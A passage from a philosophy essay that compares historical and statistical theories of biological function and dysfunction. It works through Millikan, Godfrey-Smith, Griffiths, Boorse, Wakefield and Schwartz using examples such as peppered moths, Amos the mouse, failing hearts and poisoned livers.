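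The historical account does need some statistics, because Millikan's correlation clause compares success rates with and without the trait. A success rate of 1% with the trait against 0.2% without it is enough, if the case meets her other conditions. A much higher rate is not enough if it is the same without the trait. For example, if 95% of the birds that shake their feathers at dusk survive the night, and so do 95% of those that don't, then surviving the night is not the function of feather-shaking.

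Predators took the eggs from about 65% of the yellow warbler nests studied in *Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence*, but pairs that gave many distraction displays lost significantly fewer. Gómez-Serrano and López-López (2016), in *Deceiving predators*, studied Kentish plovers on Spanish beaches where predators took only 6% to 25% of nests. There too, nests survived longer when the parents put more effort into defending them. The evidence that the displays have a function is much the same for both species, despite the large difference in predation. It isn't conclusive for either, since parents that display vigorously may also be better at other things, such as hiding a nest.

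Which past items we compare also matters. Every sperm from which a living person descends reached an egg, so the success rate among a sperm's direct ancestors is 100%. To work out what the tail is for, we have to include the sperm that failed, because the 100% rate applies equally to every other trait the successful sperm had.

Historical theorists should concede to defenders of the statistical account that functions are partly a matter of frequency, since a function can depend on whether 1% is more than 0.2%. But these frequencies are past ones, they matter only in comparison with each other, and they count only because they help to explain why the trait exists. None of them has to be high. Millikan can consistently say in *Biofunctions* that proper functions do not correspond to averages or regularities.

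The objection is harder to answer when it uses Millikan's own criticisms against her. Wright held that behaviour is directed at a goal only if it "tends to" bring the goal about. Millikan asks how strong the tendency must be and thinks any answer would be arbitrary. She also mentions but sets aside the question of which class of cases to measure it in. Both questions also apply to her own definition. The first has a good answer, because any positive difference is enough if it helps to explain the copying, so nobody has to choose a minimum success rate.

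The second is more troublesome, as the peppered moths show. Suppose that 60 of 100 dark moths and 30 of 100 pale ones escape the birds in a sooty wood, while 20 of 100 dark moths and 70 of 100 pale ones escape in a clean wood. Dark wings are then correlated with escape in the sooty wood. Over the two woods together, they are correlated with being eaten, because only 80 of 200 dark moths escape, against 100 of 200 pale ones.

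Millikan's third clause helps settle which group of moths to count, so the choice isn't left to whoever is counting. Dark moths multiplied near Manchester because of what happened in the sooty woods, so the correlation in those woods explains why their descendants exist. This works when a lineage has lived mostly in one kind of place. If moths moved constantly between sooty and clean woods, there might be no single right group to count, and it might then be indeterminate whether dark wings had the function of hiding them.

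### One lucky success

A function with a tiny success rate can still have a huge number of past successes. Hardly any sperm reach an egg, but every human ever conceived came from one that did. A function based on a single past success is a stranger case.

Suppose a moth hatches with a new spot on its wing. A bird attacks, mistakes the spot for an eye and hesitates, and the moth escapes. The moth has thousands of descendants with the same spot, but no bird ever attacks any of them. Is the spot's function to startle birds?

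Millikan's wording seems to allow a single success to fix a function. In her rough definition of 1989, an item exists because of "this or these performances", which leaves room for just one. The spot also correlates with escape, though only in a thin sense, since the correlation rests on a single attack. With the spot, the escape rate is 100%, from one escape in one attack. If moths without it escaped from 20 attacks in 100, their rate is 20%.

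Whether a lucky escape can give the moth's spot a function depends largely on where the luck came in. The moth may have been lucky only in meeting a bird that the spot could fool, in which case the spot still saved it. But if a gust of wind carried the moth out of reach while the bird was striking, the spot contributed nothing, and it has no function however many descendants inherit it. Millikan treats a similar case the same way, holding that a hoverfly that faces in the right direction only because the wind blew him round has conformed to his rule by accident.

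So one success could be enough on Millikan's definition, if the trait caused that success and the success explains the later copies. Neander's definition requires natural selection of the genotype, and a theorist who accepts it could reasonably hesitate to count one escape as selection. The case for a function also looks weaker as time passes. After a thousand generations without an attack, the spot survives much more because it is harmless than because of that one escape. By then it would have no function under Schwartz's proposal, which counts only effects that a trait still sometimes has. The moth is best treated as a borderline case, and leaving it unresolved does little harm to the historical account.

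A derived function can exist without a single success. A rat that becomes ill after eating something will avoid that taste. Suppose it eats soap and then falls ill from an infection. On Millikan's view, it now has the biological purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever had that purpose before. The function of the avoidance is to protect the rat from poison. Millikan suspects that soap doesn't harm rats, in which case avoiding it will never protect this one from anything. The avoidance gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, and that mechanism did protect the rat's ancestors.

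## Normal conditions as the conditions of past success

Dark wings hide a moth in a sooty wood but not in a clean one, so whether they work depends on where the moth is. Everything that has a function likewise needs certain conditions to perform it. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan lists some of the conditions a washing machine needs. Its makers designed it to stand upright on a fairly level floor, in ordinary gravity and air pressure, with hot and cold water and an alternating current of about 110 volts. They expected the clothes to have ordinary dirt on them, not wet tar. If the machine fails to wash under other conditions, such as at the bottom of a lake, that doesn't make it a bad machine.

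We can't tell which conditions count by examining the washing machine. It might also clean clothes while switched off, if the floor shook in the right way. We exclude the shaking floor because we know what the makers intended, but we can't appeal to a maker's intentions for mice. Every account of function therefore has to specify the conditions. A capacity is a capacity to do something in certain circumstances, and Boorse has to say in which creatures and surroundings a contribution is typical.

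### Amos the mouse

A healthy mouse tends to run away from cats, but not under water, at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit or just after swallowing cyanide. Philosophers often deal with such exceptions by saying that the mouse runs away "under normal conditions". In her 1989 paper, Millikan asks what this phrase could mean and tests the possible answers using the example of a mouse called Amos.

Defining normal conditions as those in which Amos operates properly is circular. To operate properly is to operate according to one's design or purpose, and the theory was supposed to explain purpose.

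Normal conditions are hard to define as average conditions. The average place in the universe is nearly empty and close to absolute zero, and conditions on earth have varied enormously. Normal conditions also depend on the species, since being under water is normal for a shark but not for a robin. Using the average conditions for each species doesn't solve the problem. If someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum. A vacuum would then count as normal for Amos, and the main thing Amos would do under normal conditions is explode, even though nothing about Amos had changed.

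Someone who defines normal conditions as average conditions could average over all past mice, so that one disaster would make little difference. The definition would then depend on history, and it would still give the wrong answer for animals that mostly die young. Few newly hatched green turtles get past the birds on their dash to the sea, so if we average over all past hatchlings, normal conditions for the dash will include a bird that catches the turtle.

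The remaining candidate is optimal conditions, in which Amos's design would best help him survive and multiply. These include a world without cats, and drinking water containing a wonder drug that stops cells from ageing. If Amos is diabetic, they also include someone to reliably give him insulin. But then he would do well, and we could no longer say that anything was wrong with his pancreas.

### The conditions that explain success

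Millikan answers by explaining how earlier mice escaped on the occasions when they succeeded. More exactly, the Normal conditions for performing a function are those we must mention to explain how an item's ancestors performed it on the occasions when doing so helped their lineage continue.

For escaping from cats, these conditions include oxygen and firm ground. They also include a cat, because every past escape required one. They don't include insulin injections, because ancestral mice escaped without them. Sending the other mice into space would not change these conditions, because it wouldn't alter how earlier mice escaped. The answer also avoids the circularity, because Millikan's three clauses for a direct proper function refer to past effects and copying, not to Normal conditions. We can therefore identify the function first and then ask what made its performance possible.

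Only circumstances that help explain a past success count as Normal conditions. A chameleon may have escaped a hawk while sitting on a brown branch, but the branch's colour is not a Normal condition for camouflage. The chameleon escaped because its skin matched whatever was underneath it. Similarly, the semicircular canals of the inner ear help people to stay upright, and until recently people used them only in the earth's gravity. The canals work on the same principle in weaker gravity, so Millikan holds that astronauts walking on the moon use them for their proper purpose.

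This applies her descriptive generality requirement to conditions instead of effects. Without it, any novelty would put an organ outside its Normal conditions and excuse its failures. Deciding which novelties matter can be difficult, both for organs and for trained systems used outside their training conditions.

Normal conditions can be very rare. Most wild seeds land on infertile ground, but fertile ground is still a Normal condition for growing into a plant, because the seeds that left descendants landed on it. A gap between the birds is a Normal condition for a hatchling turtle's dash to the sea. A female within reach is a Normal condition for a male hoverfly's chase, although he often chases a pebble or a midge. *Explanation in Biopsychology* (Millikan, 1993) describes such norms as ideals rather than averages. On average, little fish get eaten by bigger fish, but that is not biologically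 normal for little fish, because being eaten did not help their ancestors reproduce.

### Defects and missing conditions

When an item fails, we can tell whether the item or its surroundings are at fault by comparing both with what past successes depended on. Grey squirrels flee in zigzags, which works well against a heavier predator but badly against a car, so a squirrel killed by a car may have had nothing wrong with it.

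Millikan expects missing conditions to be an especially common cause of failure in behaviour. An animal can regulate its own temperature and blood supply, often by several methods at once. People cool down by sweating, widening their capillaries, becoming lethargic and moving somewhere cooler. But a predator needs an unwary rabbit or a gazelle in poor condition, and it can't produce either. Millikan applies the point to thought as well. Belief-forming systems have the function of forming true beliefs, but they too depend on help from the world, so false beliefs could be frequent, or even average, without being Normal.

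A missing condition can also cause a defect. If someone runs a washing machine on the wrong voltage, it may at first fail only because the voltage is wrong. If the motor then burns out, the machine is defective, and correcting the voltage will no longer fix it. Similarly, an organ can become defective if it develops without something it needs. This may be part of why Millikan came to think that true malfunction is rare, since we can often trace a defect to an earlier abnormality in the surroundings. But a doctor or mechanic also needs to know what is wrong now. A reasonable test is whether restoring the Normal conditions would restore the performance. If it would, the item itself is probably sound.

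### Ancient and modern history

Millikan's answer depends on past success, but a trait may have succeeded in different ways at different times. Some biologists think that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. The electrical systems that some eels now use to stun prey may once have only sensed it. If the earliest success determined a trait's function, the function of bones might be to store phosphate rather than to hold an animal up.

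In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the modern history view, which holds that only recent selection determines an item's function. Schwartz (1999) quotes his definition in full in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*. Like Millikan's, it concerns families of items that inherit properties by copying. An item has the function F if it exists now partly because past members of its family succeeded "under selection in the recent past", and if selection favoured them because an inherited property enabled them to do F. The members must also be parts of a "biologically real" system and have succeeded by contributing to its fitness.

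The selection may have changed nothing and only kept the trait in place by removing animals in which it worked badly. Godfrey-Smith can therefore keep biologists' distinction between what a behaviour is for and how it evolved. On his view both questions are about the past, but the first is only about the recent past.

The modern history view also deals with vestigial traits, which remain after they have stopped being useful. When populations of animals move into caves, their eyes tend to become smaller, simpler and less effective. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, these remnants would still be for seeing, as their ancestors' eyes were, and every blind cave fish would have eyes that fail to perform their function.

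Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, points out that an organ must still have a function in order to malfunction, so a trait isn't vestigial just because it can't do what it used to do. He also wants to prevent functions from fluctuating wildly whenever the environment changes for a while. He therefore calls a trait a vestige relative to a function F if it hasn't contributed to fitness by doing F for an "evolutionarily significant time period". This is a period in which, given the mutation rate and the size of the population, we would expect enough variants to appear for significant degeneration of the trait to be possible.

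Some invented figures show how the measure works. Suppose that one in every 100,000 copies of a gene mutates in each generation in a way that shrinks the eye, and that each fish carries two copies. A population of a million fish will produce about 20 such mutations per generation, and a population of 500 will produce one every 100 generations. If 20 mutations are enough, the large population will have them after one generation and the small one after 2,000, although the mutations would then need time to spread. Eyes could become vestigial much sooner in the large population. Griffiths accepts that a trait can be a vestige in one population and not in another, and thinks this fits the way biologists use the word.

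Because the measure uses expected rather than actual mutations, a trait that has stayed intact by luck can still be vestigial. A trait can also be vestigial with respect to one function and acquire another. Griffiths takes an example from Darwin, in which certain primates first bared their teeth to prepare for attack and later to express anger. In humans, only the expressive function remains.

If the human appendix is vestigial and no longer has a function, it can't malfunction, yet appendicitis is plainly a disorder. The psychiatric theorist Jerome Wakefield replies that the dysfunction is in the inflamed tissues, not in the appendix as a whole. In *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* (2018), Paul Griffiths and John Matthewson sympathise with this reply but find it rather ad hoc. Inflamed tissue could count as a dysfunction in almost any organ, and appendicitis does seem to be a disorder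 of the appendix.

### When recent selection is missing

The modern history view has a more serious problem with organs that work well. Selection requires inherited differences that affect fitness, and for most traits nobody knows whether such differences have existed recently. Schwartz argues that they may be scarce in the most important traits. In an experiment he describes, Stearns and Kawecki introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least.

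Even when harmful variants appear, selection may remove them because of an effect other than the trait's supposed function. Researchers who thought that the Syk gene was important for immune cells bred mice that lacked it. Most of the mice died before birth or soon afterwards, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain the gene because of its effect on blood vessels, whatever it also does for immunity. Similarly, Schwartz imagines a mutation that makes feathers worse both for flying and for keeping a chick warm. If the chicks die of cold before they can fly, selection has not recently favoured good feathers for flight, so on a strict modern history view those feathers would not be for flying.

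Godfrey-Smith accepts this risk, saying that if traits persist largely through inertia, many statements about their functions will turn out to be false. Griffiths softens the requirement by including selection that would have occurred if mutations had not been unexpectedly scarce. This helps when variation is missing through luck, but not in the case of the chicks.

Schwartz proposes that a trait has the function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, however long ago, and if doing F has recently made an important contribution to the survival and reproduction of its bearers. On this account, feathers are for flying, because any plausible explanation of their structure includes some past selection for flight, and they still help birds to fly. The eyes of naked mole rats are not for seeing, because they have not recently enabled the animals to see.

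This rule seems better, since finding out what a heart is for shouldn't require a survey of recent mutations. But, like the weak etiological theory, it needs an account of what "contributes" means that doesn't compare animals that have the trait with animals that lack it. Schwartz relies here on Cummins's kind of analysis. His rule also leaves "recently" undefined.

### Moths, toads and vague boundaries

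Whether something counts as a failure can depend on how far back we look. When soot first blackened the trees around Manchester, pale wings were still for hiding moths, but a condition that had made this possible, pale lichen, was missing. If the trees stay black for long enough, hiding moths will no longer be the function of pale wings, and wings that don't hide a moth on a black trunk will not be failing. Boorse objects that the historical account has no principled way to say how much time must pass.

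Griffiths and Matthewson add a case in which function seems to change with place. Cane toads are still spreading across Australia. At the front of the invasion, selection favours large toads that hop fast in one direction and have weakened immune systems. In the settled populations behind the front, selection works against such toads. This raises the question of how far behind the front a toad must live before its weak immune system counts as dysfunctional.

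Griffiths and Matthewson reply that functions do change gradually, over time and across space, and that a boundary can be vague without being unprincipled. Medicine has many sharp boundaries, such as the cut-offs for obesity and diabetes, but doctors impose these on continuous differences for practical reasons. They also describe a case they call "objectively vague". Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, when they are weaned. In some human populations, including northern Europeans, selection favoured adults who kept producing it. An adult who can't digest lactose is therefore functioning normally if their ancestry is East Asian, but has a dysfunction if it is northern European. If their ancestry is mixed, there may be no definite answer, because the facts place them between the two categories. A doctor can advise any of these people to avoid milk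 without deciding whether they have a dysfunction.

The reply is right about sharp boundaries. The soot built up gradually, so it would be odd if pale wings lost their function on a particular day. There is also a principled reason for the function to outlast the change in the trees. If the soot had washed off after five years, pale wings would have hidden moths as before, and it would be strange to say they had lost their function and then regained it.

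Griffiths's measure gives a rough answer for the moths. Dark variants were already present, so selection could begin almost at once, and the population changed from nearly all pale to nearly all dark in about fifty years. Hiding presumably stopped being the function of pale wings sometime in that period. The toad case is similar, because distance behind the front is also a measure of time. If the front advances 50 kilometres a year, a place 500 kilometres behind it has been under settled conditions for about ten years. Toads moving between the two areas would make the answer even less precise.

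But this reply does not fully answer Boorse's complaint, which was partly about the choice of a rule. Griffiths counts expected mutations, Godfrey-Smith requires recent selection, and Schwartz requires recent usefulness. These rules can give different dates for the same change in function, and evolutionary biology does not obviously favour one. For a pale moth born ten years after the soot arrived, hiding might be a function of the wings under Griffiths's rule but not under Schwartz's. All three rules give the same answer for a trait that has done the same useful thing under steady selection for millions of years.

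## Function as statistically typical contribution

Boorse, who raised the moth objection, thinks that functions don't depend on past selection. In his biostatistical theory, the standard for a part is what parts of its kind typically contribute. He developed the theory in the 1970s as an account of health, and it is still the main statistical account in the philosophy of medicine.

### Four clauses and a failing heart

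Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, quotes a version of the theory from 1997. In plainer words, its four clauses are:

1. We judge an organism against its reference class, which consists of members of its species of the same sex and age group.
2. Within that class, the normal function of a part or process is what it typically contributes to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. A disease is an internal state that lowers one of these functional abilities below typical efficiency, or a limit on ability that comes from something in the environment.
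4. Health is the absence of disease.

Boorse uses "disease" for everything pathological, including injuries and poisoning, so the third clause does the work of a definition of dysfunction.

Schwartz applies the theory to a 70-year-old man he calls Mr Smith. Doctors judge how well a heart pumps partly by its ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in its main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. The average is about 60%. After a heart attack a few years ago, Mr Smith's was about 50%, which is below average but in the normal range. It has now fallen to 20%, fluid is leaking into his lungs, and he is short of breath.

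Under the first clause, we compare his heart with the hearts of other men of about 70. Under the second, its normal function is pumping blood, since that is what these hearts typically contribute. Under the third, his heart is diseased if it pumps with less than typical efficiency. Boorse requires the efficiency to be "more than a certain distance below" the average, because otherwise about half of all hearts would be diseased. Suppose that ejection fractions in this group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that we put the limit two standard deviations below the average, at 44%. Mr Smith's 50% was then normal, with about one man in ten below him, and his 20% is far under the limit.

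The second clause needs a small change to cover men of this age, most of whom have finished having children. If a trait must contribute to survival *and* reproduction to have a function, their hearts may have no function. Schwartz changes "and" to "or". He admits that a trait that prolonged life slightly by interfering with reproduction might then have the function of doing so.

Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, points out that Boorse defines a function as a contribution to a goal, and uses "typical" only to define the word "normal" in "normal function". A part that can't make the contribution doesn't have the function. So Boorse says that a heart that can't pump at all has no function, rather than that it is still for pumping. He can call it pathological because it lacks a function that hearts in its class normally have. Few people would put it that way, but the theory does supply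 a standard that the stopped heart fails to meet, which is most of what the example requires.

### What the theory has in its favour

A physiologist can find out what the thyroid gland does, and how much hormone it usually secretes, without knowing anything about its evolution. If functions are typical contributions, she can learn the gland's normal function directly from this research. She doesn't have to ask whether there has been enough recent variation for selection to act on, as she would on a strict modern history view.

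The theory also suits the way physiologists write. Boorse reproduces a three-page textbook table of the functions, paths and connections of the human cranial nerves. General statements like these have exceptions. For example, the heart supplies the body's tissues with blood, but not in people with heart failure. Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, argues that biologists need a notion of health to say where their generalisations hold, and that Boorse's theory provides one that is suitable. He doubts that they could just report what usually happens, since perhaps only one turtle egg in a thousand becomes a healthy adult. This example doesn't count against Boorse's theory, because its statistics are about what the parts of an animal contribute to its survival, not about how many animals survive.

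Statistics can also help to explain why a standard is set where it is. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, repeats a question Boorse asked about eyesight. Both 20/20 and 20/50 vision are poor by an eagle's standards, so why do we call the first healthy and the second defective, if not because of what is common among human beings?

Boorse also wants the test to be free of value judgements, so that disapproving of a condition cannot make it a disease. Anyone can measure men's ejection fractions and count how many men have each figure.

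However, measurement alone cannot establish how well a part is working. Hausman gives the normal range for the thyroid hormone T4 as 46 to 120 micrograms per litre of serum, and levels above or below it cause trouble. If Jack's thyroid is overactive and Jill's is underactive, we cannot tell whose is working worse by surveying other people's hormone levels. We need to know what the hormone does for the body. Hausman concludes that the core of the theory is a comparison of how well parts serve the body's goals, and that statistics are useful only afterwards, for picking out a healthy level. This reading is sensible, but it gives typicality a smaller role than the theory's name suggests.

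### When everyone has the disease

Neander raised the best-known objection in 1991. If a disease that stops an organ from working spreads to nearly every member of a species, not working becomes typical. The statistical account then seems to imply that the organ has lost its normal function and that the animals are no longer diseased, though their condition hasn't improved. Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* mentions the damage that ultraviolet radiation does to frogs and toads as a real case of widespread dysfunction.

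Boorse meant the end of his third clause to cover such cases. If a virus or a toxin limits everyone's abilities, the limitation is still a disease because it comes from the environment. But Schwartz points out that this doesn't explain why an organ would still have its function when it no longer contributes anything. It also doesn't cover common diseases without a clear environmental cause. Boorse has since discussed dropping that part of the clause.

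His main reply is that what is typical must be judged over a long period, not just the present. In 2002 he wrote that "some of the species' history must be included", and that the period should be longer than "a lifetime or two" and might run to "millennia". A plague that struck every heart this year would hardly change the average over a thousand years, so all those hearts would still count as diseased.

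This postpones the problem, and for how long depends on whether we count generations or animals. Suppose the period covers the last 40 generations, and a disease becomes universal just as the population grows to ten times its former size. If every generation counts equally, the diseased state will become typical after just over 20 generations. If every animal counts equally, it will become typical after only four, because four large generations contain more animals than the 36 small ones before them. Boorse therefore has a dating problem much like the one he finds in the historical account.

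Garson thinks Boorse did not realise how much he concedes in this reply. Boorse had recommended his theory partly because it did not depend on history. He thought, for instance, that if lions had come into existence all at once, their organs would still have functions. But if what is typical depends on centuries of earlier lions, the first lions would have no typical contributions and so no normal functions. Garson argues that the other main theories that claim not to depend on history also need it, at least if they are to distinguish functions from accidents and allow for dysfunction.

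Conley replies that Garson has conflated the two parts of Boorse's theory. Only "normal" depends on the past. The heart of a suddenly created lion would contribute to the lion's survival, so it would have a function, though we couldn't yet say whether it was performing that function normally.

Conley is right about Boorse's definitions. But we need the norm to judge whether something has failed, and Conley concedes that Boorse relies on history for the norm. The accidental double of a living person is therefore a difficulty for Boorse too, not only for Millikan. If the double's heart stopped, Boorse could not call that abnormal unless he counted the double as human despite its origin.

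The two theories still use the past differently. Boorse counts earlier hearts as further cases, whereas Millikan requires them to help explain why the present heart exists. Garson recommends replacing the contrast between historical and ahistorical theories with one between theories that require such an explanation and theories that don't.

Boorse's verdicts on very common conditions are hard to reconcile. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, says that nothing typical of a species is a disease, and applies this to the Epstein-Barr virus, which may infect 95% of adults. In the same paper he reports that most people have fatty streaks, the earliest damage in atherosclerosis (the build-up of plaque in the arteries), by the age of 20, and he accepts that nearly all adults may therefore have the disease. Both verdicts could be correct if human arteries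 were cleaner for most of the past few thousand years, but we would have to examine human remains from that period to find out.

### Stiff joints at eighty

A reference class has to be narrow enough for fair comparison. Babies under six months can't walk, but there is nothing wrong with their legs. However, dividing people by age repeats the universal disease problem within each age group. In *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, Griffiths and Matthewson use the example of osteoarthritis, in which joints lose their cartilage and bone rubs painfully on bone. If most 80-year-olds have it, it is normal at that age on Boorse's theory.

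Boorse has sometimes accepted this kind of result, saying that medicine is wrong and that only "age-excessive" atherosclerosis, for example, is pathological. More recently he has considered using young adults as the standard for everyone. Griffiths and Matthewson object that this would make much of ordinary childhood pathological. They also ask why age and sex should define the classes. Boorse answers that normal physiology differs between the sexes and between age groups, but this reply uses the notion of normality that the classes were supposed to define.

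Their alternative is to look at what selection did at each age. A fetus has types of haemoglobin that suit life in the womb, and adult types later replace them. Selection favoured each type for its own stage of life. Osteoarthritis, by contrast, may be a by-product of genes that spread because they help the young, even though they do damage later, when their bearers have few children still to come. Selection never favoured stiff, painful joints as such, so they are a dysfunction however common they become. Menopause may be different. According to the "grandmother hypothesis", selection favoured it because older women could then help to rear their grandchildren.

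This answer is better than Boorse's for osteoarthritis, but it raises a problem for ageing hearts. Hearts also weaken with age, and doctors accept an ejection fraction in a patient of 80 that would worry them in a patient of 20. If this weakening is also a by-product, then the average heart at 80 is somewhat dysfunctional and looks normal only in comparison with other hearts of that age. Some biologists and philosophers would welcome that conclusion, but a cardiologist who wants to know which elderly patients have something unusual wrong with them will still need Boorse's reference class.

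### The poisoned liver

How an organ should function also depends on what is happening to the body. The gut digests less during a hard run, but a runner's gut isn't diseased just because most guts are digesting more at that moment. The natural response is to compare it only with the guts of other people who are running.

The philosopher Elselijn Kingma showed in 2010 the problem with comparing an organ only with others in the same situation. A liver poisoned by a paracetamol overdose does what livers typically do after such an overdose, so by this standard it is normal, although the patient may be dying. Boorse seems to have two options. He can ignore the situation and call the runner's gut diseased, or he can take account of it and call the poisoned liver healthy.

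Hausman avoids this problem by judging a part on what it is able to do, not on what it is doing. A runner's gut could digest a meal if she stopped and rested, whereas the poisoned liver has lost the ability to do its work in other circumstances, including ordinary ones. Hausman distinguishes circumstances, such as a heavy meal or a rainstorm, from the environment, which stays much the same throughout a life. We judge a part by how it would respond across the relevant circumstances, assuming the other parts of the body are working adequately. To decide whether the result is healthy, we compare it with functioning in "benchmark" environments, which are widespread, stable and long-lasting. Without this comparison, scurvy would count as healthy wherever nobody could get vitamin C.

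This deals well with a liver that has lasting damage. A drug that blocks an organ for an hour and then wears off is a less clear case. The organ would work if the drug were gone, just as the gut would work if the run were over. To call only the first a dysfunction, we have to count the drug as part of the organ's condition and the run as part of the gut's circumstances. That seems right, but Hausman's definitions don't quite justify it. His benchmark environments also reintroduce some history, since they are the ones in which the species has kept up its numbers.

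Justin Garson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a more elaborate answer in 2014, which Griffiths and Matthewson set out. It has four steps:

1. An organ has a function Y in a reference class if there is a non-negligible probability that the organ contributes to survival or inclusive fitness, and a non-negligible probability that, when it does contribute, it does so by doing Y.
2. The situations appropriate for Y are the smallest set that includes practically all those in which doing Y contributes.
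3. Outside these situations, the appropriate rate of Y is close to zero. Inside them, it is a rate that contributes adequately, compared with the other rates that are physiologically possible for the organ in that situation.
4. The organ is dysfunctional if there is at least one appropriate situation in which it can't do Y at the appropriate rate.

The runner's gut passes this test if digesting during a hard run wouldn't help her, because a rate near zero is then the right one. The poisoned liver fails because it can no longer clear the blood fast enough when that would be useful, such as after an ordinary glass of wine. It fails even if no human liver could have cleared the overdose itself.

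So Kingma's dilemma has an answer, but it relies little on typicality, because an adequate rate is not the same as a typical one. Griffiths and Matthewson add that "physiologically possible" can't mean possible for this damaged liver, so it must mean possible for livers in some wider group. Garson and Piccinini don't say how to choose that group, and someone could choose it to suit a verdict they had already reached.

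### Functions that parts rarely perform

Almost no sperm ever reaches an egg, so the sperm case seems to refute a theory of typical contributions. Boorse replies that the functional unit is the whole ejaculate, not the single sperm. Liver cells can all do their jobs at once, but 300 million sperm can't all fertilize the same egg. If each dead sperm were a dysfunction, every male mammal would have a disease. Boorse cites a medical handbook that classes a semen sample as normal with up to a quarter of its sperm dead and up to half of them moving badly.

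Boorse accepts that most ejaculates fertilise nothing either. Hausman supplies the further point Boorse needs by defining a part's function as what it typically contributes to the *probability* that the body achieves its goals. A typical ejaculate raises the chance of conception, even if conception seldom follows. A hoverfly's chase may raise his chance of mating in the same way.

This is a good defence, because rare success refutes only the view that functions are typical *performances*, not the view that they are typical contributions to a probability. The individual sperm remains a problem, though. If an ejaculate of 300 million sperm has a 5% chance of leading to conception, each sperm's share of that chance is about one in six billion. Boorse has to say that a sperm without a tail is not defective in the sense that matters to health, while Millikan can say that it is defective and that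 the man who produced it is healthy.

### Dysfunction without harm

Wakefield describes the sperm similarly, but for a different reason. On his harmful dysfunction account, a condition is a disorder if and only if it harms the person by the standards of their culture and results from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function. He uses the historical notion of function, with evolution as the relevant history.

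Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, agrees with Boorse that every disorder involves the dysfunction of some part, and that dysfunction is a matter of fact, not of values, but he denies that dysfunction is enough for disorder. His examples of harmless dysfunction include situs inversus totalis, in which all the organs of the chest and abdomen are on the opposite side from usual. The cause is probably a fault in tiny hairs whose rotation in the embryo sets the body's left and right. People with this condition can be quite well, so Wakefield says they have a dysfunction but no disorder.

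Boorse replies that medicine recognises many harmless diseases, such as warts and symptomless athlete's foot. He also denies that situs inversus involves a dysfunction. If having one's heart on the right doesn't reduce survival or reproduction, putting it on the left was not a function of the hairs. But if reversed organs were once harmful and selection favoured the usual arrangement, Wakefield would have to say that the hairs still have the function of producing it, even though it no longer benefits anyone. Boorse finds this implausible. The objection has some force against a theory based on all past selection, but much less against the modern history theory or Schwartz's requirement of recent usefulness.

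A theory of functions can leave open whether a disorder must be harmful, since that is a question about medicine, but it can't so easily avoid specifying how badly a part must work before it is dysfunctional.

### How weak a heart must be

Wakefield's definition refers to a mechanism's "inability" to perform its function. Mr Smith's heart is still pumping, so inability can't mean total failure. Wakefield says that natural selection favours a range of values and that disorders fall outside it. Schwartz uses the term "line-drawing problem" for the difficulty of saying where such a range ends, and he has two objections to Wakefield's answer.

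Mr Smith did not inherit an ejection fraction of 20%, so there is no lineage of men with that trait for selection to have favoured or opposed. We could ask how selection would treat people born with such a heart, but Schwartz's other objection still applies, because selection compares variants with one another. If only 1% of babies with a certain heart defect survived to have children, selection would still favour that defect over one that let 0.5% survive.

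He illustrates this with five imaginary variants, A to E, and the expected number of offspring for each. The table adds a comparison with the average, assuming that the variants present are equally common.

| Variant | Expected offspring | All five present (average 1.74) | Without E (average 0.925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | below average | below average |
| B | 0.5 | below average | below average |
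| C | 1 | below average | above average |
| D | 2 | above average | above average |
| E | 5 | above average | absent |

Selection works against C when E is present and favours C when E is absent, although C itself is unchanged. Nothing in the table separates low but normal functioning from dysfunction. A's having the worst result doesn't justify calling only A pathological, because B does badly too, and A would no longer be the worst if we discovered a variant with no offspring.

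Griffiths and Matthewson agree that historical theorists have neglected the problem. They point out that selection doesn't simply favour the highest performance. An animal has limited resources to divide among its organs, and the best division varies with age and circumstances. So nobody's legs are defective just because they are slower than Usain Bolt's. They also accept a vague boundary, as they do for lactose. The limit on resources explains why performing below the best is not a dysfunction, but it doesn't determine how poor performance must be to count as one.

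Boorse's statistics don't settle where normal functioning ends either. He calls the lower limit "arbitrary", and thinks this seldom matters because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Schwartz shows that many diseases involve common deficits. More than 30% of the dogs in some breeds have seriously defective hips. An enlarged prostate causes serious urinary trouble in more than 17% of men over 70, and dementia of the Alzheimer's type affects about 16% of people over 85. A cut-off at the lowest 2% would count most of these cases as normal. It would also count some healthy people as dysfunctional. If every man of 20 had an ejection fraction between 50% and 70%, the lowest 2% would still fall below the cut-off, though their hearts served them perfectly well.

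Schwartz's solution is to consider the consequences of each level of functioning as well as its frequency. Suppose two areas of the brain help to control movement. Among men of 70, the 30% with the weakest functioning in the first area have symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease, but in the second area only the weakest 2% do. Doctors would surely draw the line at 30% for the first area and 2% for the second. The line moves up to include more people when weak functioning has serious consequences, and down when it has none, perhaps until it includes nobody.

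Schwartz counts a consequence only if it significantly reduces the ability to do something that has long been standard in the species. He thinks that in most cases natural selection will have acted on that ability. A vain man's disappointment with his ejection fraction of 50% therefore doesn't make his heart defective. The consequence doesn't have to be a shorter life or fewer children, since a blind person in a supportive society may live as long and have as many children as a sighted person.

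Griffiths and Matthewson reply, with some justification, that this is close to the historical account. It relies little on frequency and appeals to long-standing abilities shaped by selection, as historical theorists always have.

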